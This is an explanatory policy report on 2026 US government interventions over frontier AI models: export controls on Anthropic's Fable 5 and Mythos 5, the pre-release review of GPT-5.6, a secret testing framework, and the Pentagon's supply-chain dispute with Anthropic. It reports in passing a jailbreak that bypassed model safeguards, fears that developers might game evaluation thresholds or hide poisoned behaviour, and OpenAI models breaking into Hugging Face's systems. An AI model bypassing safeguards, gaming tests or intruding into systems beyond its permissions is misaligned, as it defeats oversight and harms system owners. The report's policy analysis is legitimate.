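Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without a draft rule or public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters concern particular customers, but the one to Anthropic covered every foreign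 national in the world, a breadth that Just Security calls unprecedented.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- 15 C.F.R. § 744.22 lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.
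- 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1) allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes no official on why these powers applied. It does cite an export-control expert who said the department had never used its power over emerging technologies before. Section 744.22 is an awkward basis for a worldwide ban because it concerns particular countries. The government could reply that a Chinese spy might use a Canadian account, but Lutnick did not say in the letter which military-intelligence uses he had in mind.

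The government also applied the ban inside the United States, where nothing crosses a border, by relying on the concept of a "deemed export". If a company in California gives controlled chip designs to a Canadian engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to Canada. The rule covers only the "release" of technology or source code, so the government needs to show that an AI model is controlled technology and that letting someone use the model releases it. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

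### Does answering a prompt release technology?

Suppose a Canadian student in Boston asks Fable 5 to correct a spreadsheet formula. The model runs on a server, and the student receives a line of text. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers whether the export could be the model's weights, its answers, or access to the running model.

The weights fit the law best, since anyone who has them has the technology itself. But they never leave the servers, so the student does not receive them. A control on the weights would mainly restrict foreign employees at Anthropic who work with them. Rozenshtein points out that this might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

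Access to the running model fits the definition of an export much less well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes that a user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export when the provider transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which its members would have had little reason to do if they thought the law already covered it.

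The government's best answer is that if competitors can copy much of a model's ability by training on its outputs, a technique called distillation, access starts to look like a slow release of the technology. The Harvard essay responds by comparing model use to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs after translating it from human-readable source code. A skilled person can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. By analogy, the possibility of laborious copying should not turn every use of a model into a release. This argument is strong, and it is especially hard to see how one corrected formula could release the technology behind Fable 5.

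The government could more plausibly base the order on the models' answers. BIS rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, which include some software for cyberattacks. A working exploit might qualify, and Anthropic would clearly have released it to whoever asked. But a corrected formula would not qualify. Lutnick also restricted the models rather than particular answers, and did not say which controlled items the answers would help someone build.

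Rozenshtein concludes that the government could defend a total ban on access only as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's filters were too weak to block the dangerous answers. The legal case then depends on the disputed facts about Amazon's finding. Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible before the letter became public. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI later told Fortune that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". The published letter supports Bullock's view, because it relies on access to the models but contains no explanation of how that access releases anything.

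The Harvard essay also considers whether another law would have served better. Sanctions law already covers some cloud services, but it bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. The government could have put model weights on the export-control list. A Biden-era rule would have done that, but the Trump administration abandoned it in 2025.

### Legion's lawsuit

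Anthropic complied with the order and did not challenge it in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek a temporary block on enforcement.

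Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and that the order conflicted with the protection for informational materials. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion also argued that no existing export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model. Legion said Anthropic had acted "under threat of enforcement consequences" rather than simply choosing to withdraw the service.

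Legion dropped the case after the models became available again, as its lawyers confirmed on 31 July in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). So the court never decided whether using a hosted model counts as an export, and the government could rely on the theory that it does again. A developer with a good legal argument may also have little reason to test it in court. Anthropic got its models back faster by negotiating than it could have expected to by suing, and it needed the government's goodwill for later releases.

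### Objections from security professionals

On Sunday 14 June, security experts led by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, published an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted more than 40 signatures that evening, and the number soon passed 100. The signatories included people from Adobe, Zoom, Nvidia and Google.

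The signatories argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers, who could use other tools. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that they called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 was better at this than any other model. The letter is more persuasive on a narrower point, that blocking the bypass in one model protected nobody if the bypass gave people only help they could already get from GPT-5.5 or Kimi.

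The order also cut off foreign users, including the UK's AI Security Institute, which was in the middle of testing the models. This stopped some of the independent testing that might have settled how dangerous they were. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it.

The order may make companies less willing to share findings with the government. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, warned that AI developers might become less open with officials about their models. Testers might also become less open. Some Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic, and a cloud company that values its relationship with a developer might hesitate to report the next finding. But if the government never acts on such reports, developers have less reason to fix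 what testers find.

### Questions from Congress

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked what evidence supported the claim about military intelligence, who had tested the model, and whether other available models had the same ability. They also asked whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem, which official could restore access, and by what criteria. They requested answers by 26 June.

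In one question, the members asked whether the department had consulted other agencies or given public notice. They read § 4817, which covers emerging technologies, as requiring both before the department identifies a technology for control.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, addressed part of this at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said there had been no interagency review and that none was required. An ordinary licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but an "is informed" letter does not need their formal approval. He may well be right about § 744.22, but his answer does not explain how the department could also rely on § 4817 without the process the members had asked about.

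Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had contacted the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Asked if BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this was the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). If officials first learned of the finding on 11 June, they had about a day to evaluate it before Lutnick sent the letter. A day could be enough to reproduce a jailbreak, but it leaves little time to compare Fable 5 with other models.

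Members of both parties were uneasy about the method. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, worried about improvised enforcement, and Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before increasing its funding. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler pointed to the voluntary framework in the president's executive order of 2 June and added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the framework.

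### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior engineers to Washington over the weekend after the order. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, went through the models' behaviour line by line with government specialists. According to the official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA rejected its first changes as inadequate. The Treasury, Cairncross's office and the White House science office also joined the technical talks. The government had imposed the order without an interagency review but lifted it only after the heads of several agencies approved the changes.

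Mythos 5 came back first. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners". *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the terms, under which Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed offline, although it had the stronger safeguards. This makes sense if officials trusted the named organisations more than they trusted any filter. The arrangement resembles Anthropic's original approach to Mythos Preview, except that the government had now approved the list.

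Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. International partners in Project Glasswing still had to wait for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government.

The main technical change was the additional classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but produces more false positives. Anthropic says that when the technique gets through, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. If the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work, as Anthropic maintains, the change interrupted programmers more often for a small gain in security at best. Moussouris later criticised "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". Officials could answer that a known way around the safeguards might have led to more dangerous methods, but they have not shown that it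 did.

Anthropic also reported that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI said this about the old ones, its view is hard to reconcile with an emergency order to withdraw the model. An agency could consider safeguards strong overall and still want one gap closed, but it would normally allow more than 90 minutes for the repair.

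In his letter ending the controls, described by Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, to report malicious activity to the government, and to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Anthropic set out its promises in more detail, alongside the severity scale for jailbreaks that it was drafting with other companies:

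- Before releasing a model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, it will let government testers examine both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside them.
- It will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and let them test the repairs.
- It will send the government its reports on misuse before publishing them.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.

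These promises give the government earlier and better information than it had in June, when a chance remark on a phone call may have been decisive. They bind Anthropic much more than they bind officials. Anthropic did not get the process it had asked for, which would have been set by statute and "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company failed to meet its commitments.

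## The US government's pre-release review and the delayed release of GPT-5.6

On 2 June, ten days before the Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on how officials could examine powerful new models before release. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invited developers to take part voluntarily and gave agencies 60 days to work out the details. Twenty-four days after the signing, OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6, so the company and the government had to settle the terms of that release before the rules existed.

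The order was a change of direction for Trump. Within hours of returning to office, he had rescinded a Biden-era order that required frontier developers to share safety test results with the government (Loesel, 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*). Less than two weeks before issuing the new order, he postponed a White House ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological edge, O'Brien reported for the Associated Press.

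### What the order provides

Under the order, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian cyber-defence agency) develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA designates these models after consulting CISA and White House officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that this gives the final word to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian regulator. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking and is used to keeping tests secret, but it also spies on foreign networks, so it may have its own uses for the models it examines.

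There is a good reason to keep the tests secret. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, the startup founder Siméon Campos warned that AI companies might "game" benchmarks to get around regulation. A developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. But secrecy also makes it harder for developers to tell whether their next model will be covered. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

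Developers who join the voluntary framework can ask whether a model they are still building is covered. If it is, they can let officials examine it for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive it. News reports often got this wrong. O'Brien, for example, wrote that the government could vet models for up to a month before their public release. If a developer wanted its trusted partners to have a model on 1 October, officials could start testing it on 1 September, and the public would get it some time after the partners did. The order sets no limit on how long the public waits.

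The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, with the stated aims of promoting secure innovation and strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order contains no other criteria and no rule for resolving disagreements about a partner.

Under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't cite this part as their authority for a licence, but it doesn't ban licensing. Another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have by law, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days later. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so if a review took 45 days, the developer could not go to court to enforce the 30-day limit.

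### The vulnerability clearinghouse

The order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days, with AI companies and infrastructure operators joining voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates scanning to avoid duplicate work, confirms that reported flaws are real, decides which to fix first and helps distribute patches. This could help open-source maintainers, who were already struggling with the number of AI-assisted reports. The order separately told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Project Glasswing had mostly left out organisations of this size.

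The White House launched the clearinghouse as GOLD EAGLE on 14 July and said it had already begun to take in and rank vulnerabilities. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that later sued the government for its AI rules, objects in its *Complaint* (2026) that officials did not name any participating company, publish the terms of participation or identify a legal basis. The group also argues that the clearinghouse depends on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. Those protections lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress has since extended them only for short periods. A senior official admitted at the launch that without them "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

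### GPT-5.6 by date

OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release of GPT-5.6 since before the order against Anthropic, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On Wednesday 24 June, Sam Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners.

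Axios reported the request on 25 June and described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The source said officials had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

OpenAI's own results give that description some support. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third as many output tokens. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI rated it below the Critical level.

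On 26 June OpenAI released the models as a limited preview for unnamed partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". *DeepLearning.AI's* newsletter article *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* said there were around 20 partners and called them government-approved. OpenAI's more cautious wording could mean that it picked the partners itself and only told officials who they were.

OpenAI agreed to the request but objected to it in the same announcement. It wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI accepted the restriction in the short term because it considered this the best route to a broad release while officials developed the framework. Altman told employees in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model" and that he hoped for a general release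 a couple of weeks later. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, then tested the models further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On Tuesday 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had approved the launch. OpenAI announced that night that the models would launch publicly on Thursday 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) also reported the planned date.

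A White House official disputed that the government had approved the release. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop* about the clearance, adding that choices about when to release a model and how widely "rest entirely with the companies". This may be legally correct, since OpenAI had received a request and not an order, but it is a poor description of what happened. Altman wrote publicly that OpenAI had planned an open launch and was starting with a limited preview because the government had asked it to.

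### The secret framework

The 60 days ran out on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official told Axios that the framework was complete but declined to reveal its contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order made the tests classified but not the framework, and many observers had expected to read it. The official said the government was not going to "broadcast" everything unclassified.

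On 4 August officials went through the framework with a group of companies, which agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). Smaller AI developers were unhappy about the secrecy. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that allies outside the process would have to guess how it worked, and that it was unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner.

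Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of the framework's contents, citing people briefed on the meetings. A covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". During the government's 30 days, the models stay in high-security environments that limit employees' access and keep detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.

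Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were as close as possible to the public version. This makes the tests more realistic, because late changes to a model or its safeguards can change what users can do. But officials may then find a problem only when the developer is ready to launch, when a delay is most disruptive.

The framework leaves out open models, which are the hardest to control after release, and officials included an assurance that nothing in it restricts them once they are released. The government could argue that reviewing American open models would not stop anyone from using Chinese ones. But in principle a developer could now avoid the review by releasing a model openly, which is riskier.

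Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act requests for the text on 7 August, and several senators wrote to the administration seeking it. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported in September that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to publish the text.

Protect Democracy sued four agencies on 1 September. Its main complaint, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, is that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release products and which customers get access, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. In court the group also gave a practical reason for publication. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, outside evaluators studied how it happened but could not know whether the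 government's review tested for that kind of behaviour.

In mid-September the government released 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). On 30 October, ONCD refused to release the most important records. It did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government provided a list of what it was withholding, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises.

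| Withheld records | Date in 2026 | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework itself | 31 July | 7 | National security; the 2015 law on sharing cyber information; privileged government communications |
| A draft executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 | Privileged government communications |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners cleared for early access | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

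The national-security exemption applies to classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Perhaps the document contains some classified details, such as the threshold, or officials classified it later. If only some details were classified, the government could normally black them out and release the rest, but ONCD said it could not separate any part for release.

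The 28 messages are the best evidence of who chooses the partners. ONCD withheld them, saying the names came from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. So a developer apparently sends officials a customer list, and officials tell the developer which customers they have cleared. The earliest message is from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's preview began. If these descriptions are accurate, the scope of an early release does not "rest entirely with the companies".

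The government also identified the draft order of 24 May as its record of the legal authority for the framework and for GOLD EAGLE. It is withholding the draft, so outsiders can't assess its legal reasoning. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the government may keep these records secret.

### Whether the arrangement amounts to licensing

A licensing system requires a company to get permission before it acts and lets the government punish it if it doesn't. The order of 2 June contains no such requirement. The dispute is over whether companies can realistically refuse.

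The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest argument that companies can't refuse the government's requests. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's steps together created a licensing regime, though it concedes that no single step did. Officials set the standards, choose who gets early access and influence when everyone else does. In this view, the export controls on Anthropic are an implicit threat behind every later request. Jeffrey Kessler's July remark about the "tools" his export-control bureau could use if companies ignored the framework made that threat more explicit.

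OpenAI's case only partly fits this argument, because the company was already cooperating before the government acted against Anthropic. But the request to limit GPT-5.6 came after OpenAI had seen Anthropic lose its two best models within hours, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing would do it serious harm.

The Center for American Progress accepts that the government sometimes needs to restrict a model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give the government temporary power to do this, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Its main fear is favouritism. It suggests, for example, that officials could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out if it did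 while the lists of partners are secret.

Critics closer to the administration have reached similar conclusions. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, had already described an improvised licensing regime during the dispute over Mythos Preview. On 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the new order had created an involuntary licensing regime in practice, and that nobody knew how to get a licence. Even officials, it said, did not seem to know which safety standards would satisfy them. The August framework may have helped the companies that were allowed to read it, but its undefined terms still leave officials broad discretion.

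Lawyers have made the same criticism. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the order as continuing Trump's preference for governing through broad executive discretion. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) also concluded that the result was in practice a licensing system, despite the order's disclaimer.

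The administration responds that all testing and meetings are voluntary and that companies make the final decision. The source who spoke to Axios in June also denied that the government had suddenly become stricter, and said that this was what happened with models as capable as Mythos. The burden on OpenAI was fairly light, since a 13-day delay is short compared with the time it takes to approve a new drug.

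"De facto licensing" still seems a fair description for companies with closed models at the level of Mythos. They have strong reasons to wait for officials' agreement, and officials have shown that they can take a model off the market. But the companies lack the protection that usually comes with licensing. A company refused an ordinary licence gets a formal decision it can challenge in court, whereas OpenAI got a request and would have had no decision to appeal if it had disagreed. Members of Congress have proposed bills to replace this arrangement with statutory rules.

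David Sacks objected to the restrictions for a different reason. At the end of June, he wrote that Trump had promised to win a global AI race by being pro-innovation, and warned, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." Earlier that month he had defended the government's action against Anthropic, so he may have been more worried about restrictions becoming routine. Axios noted that Chinese companies would not face the same delays, and that two security evaluations had found Chinese models already as good as the best American ones in cybersecurity. If that is right, holding back an American model does less to protect defenders and hurts its developer more.

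A thirteen-day delay will not decide a race between countries, but a similar delay at every release could noticeably slow American companies. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, argued that these companies progressed rapidly partly because they constantly overtook each other. Other business leaders cared more about predictability. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supports clear regulation but complained that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Publishing the framework would help with Pincus's complaint, but not with Sacks's objection to delay.

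### The White House Accord

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's new official term for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The one-page agreement calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

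In The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained how the layers would work. Each company would have robust internal controls, ways to detect problems and its own risk reviews. Outside auditors and evaluators would then check its work, and its board would independently review the auditors' reports.

These promises cover how the companies supervise themselves. Neither Basu nor Zuckerberg mentions a promise to delay a dangerous model, report its abilities to the government or publish audit results. If an auditor found weak safeguards in a model, the board would learn about it, but customers might not.

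The Accord has no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The Accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for stricter rules. Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, stressed that it was only "a start". Sacks was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety.

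The value of the audits will depend on the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from strict requirements, but it is a good question because a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor may prefer a lenient one.

In December the White House added deadlines. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with SpaceX listed in place of xAI. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

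## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over permitted uses

When officials intervened over Mythos, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, they wanted tighter restrictions on the models, but earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had told Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled the company a risk to its supply chain. The dispute was about limits on intended use and whether a supplier can hold a government to them. It did not start with a finding that the model had dangerous capabilities.

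### The contract and its two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. In July the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

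Anthropic gave the military more freedom than it gave ordinary customers. Its terms allowed the Pentagon to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The Pentagon worked under these terms without calling them a security risk, and granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

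In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

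Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two limits on different grounds. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully hold scattered records on millions of people, too many for its staff to read, but a model could turn them into a profile of each person. A more reliable model might remove the objection to autonomous warfare, but it would increase the concern about surveillance.

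According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. It objected to letting a company set the limit.

### How the talks broke down

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply chain risk, or possibly to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the second treats as essential a product that the first treats as too risky to use.

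Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide what the Pentagon wanted. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth wrote that his department must have "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" and accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He ordered the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic replied that no intimidation or punishment would change its position on "mass domestic surveillance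 or fully autonomous weapons".

Private negotiations continued anyway. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What the label bars contractors from doing

Congress wrote the supply chain laws to keep compromised technology out of government systems. For instance, a foreign spy agency might hide malicious code in a router that the military later buys. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that the government had never before designated an American company a supply chain risk.

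Hegseth used two laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under the two laws had to go to different courts, so the orders of February and March had different outcomes.

| Order | Who had to stop doing what | Result in court by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post | All federal agencies had to stop using Anthropic's products | California court ruled against most of the agencies that carried it out |
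| Hegseth's post | Military contractors had to end all business with Anthropic | Unlawful; the government conceded that no statute supported it |
| § 3252 designation | Anthropic could not supply national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | Unlawful |
| § 4713 designation | The Pentagon and its contractors had to keep Claude out of the department's systems | Upheld by two votes to one |

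Hegseth's post would have restricted contractors much more than the formal letters do. If an aircraft manufacturer used Claude in targeting software for the Air Force and to write advertisements for its passenger jets, the post would have required it to give up both uses to keep its military work. Under the letters, it would only have to remove Claude from the targeting software. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the designation applied only to Claude's use "as a direct part of" Pentagon contracts.

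The designation still alarmed many customers. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic about it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

### The California rulings

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her, including the § 3252 designation, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

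Lin relied mainly on the First Amendment, which protects criticism of the government. She concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for making the dispute public. Hegseth had complained in his post of the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, that the risk had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government replied that it would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin didn't believe this, because the military had accepted the same limits for two years, and officials raised a supply chain risk only after the dispute became public.

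She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. A response could have corrected Michael's misunderstanding of the technology. In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic showed with uncontradicted evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it.

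The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model. This worry has some basis, since testers can miss behaviour that a developer has hidden well. But it applies to every AI supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. The Pentagon also tests each new version and decides when to install it.

Finally, Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in § 3252, which concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. She read this as covering hidden attacks, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. Hegseth had also failed to explain why milder measures would not work. The required risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, rather than from the department's intelligence under secretary. Anthropic lost its separate claim that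 Trump had exceeded his powers.

Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal.

### The Washington rulings

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. The decision concerned interim harm, and National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* argued that it did not endorse Hegseth's actions. At the hearing in May, Karen Henderson, one of the three judges, called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford's (2026) *US panel weighs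 if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*.

On 25 September her two colleagues outvoted her. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding that Claude posed a security risk covered by the law, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The decision depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate" in § 4713. That section's definition of supply chain risk covers attempts to sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that the whole list implies bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority gave the word a neutral dictionary meaning: skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something. The relevant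 issue was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". On this reading, a supplier that openly limits how its product works can be a supply chain risk.

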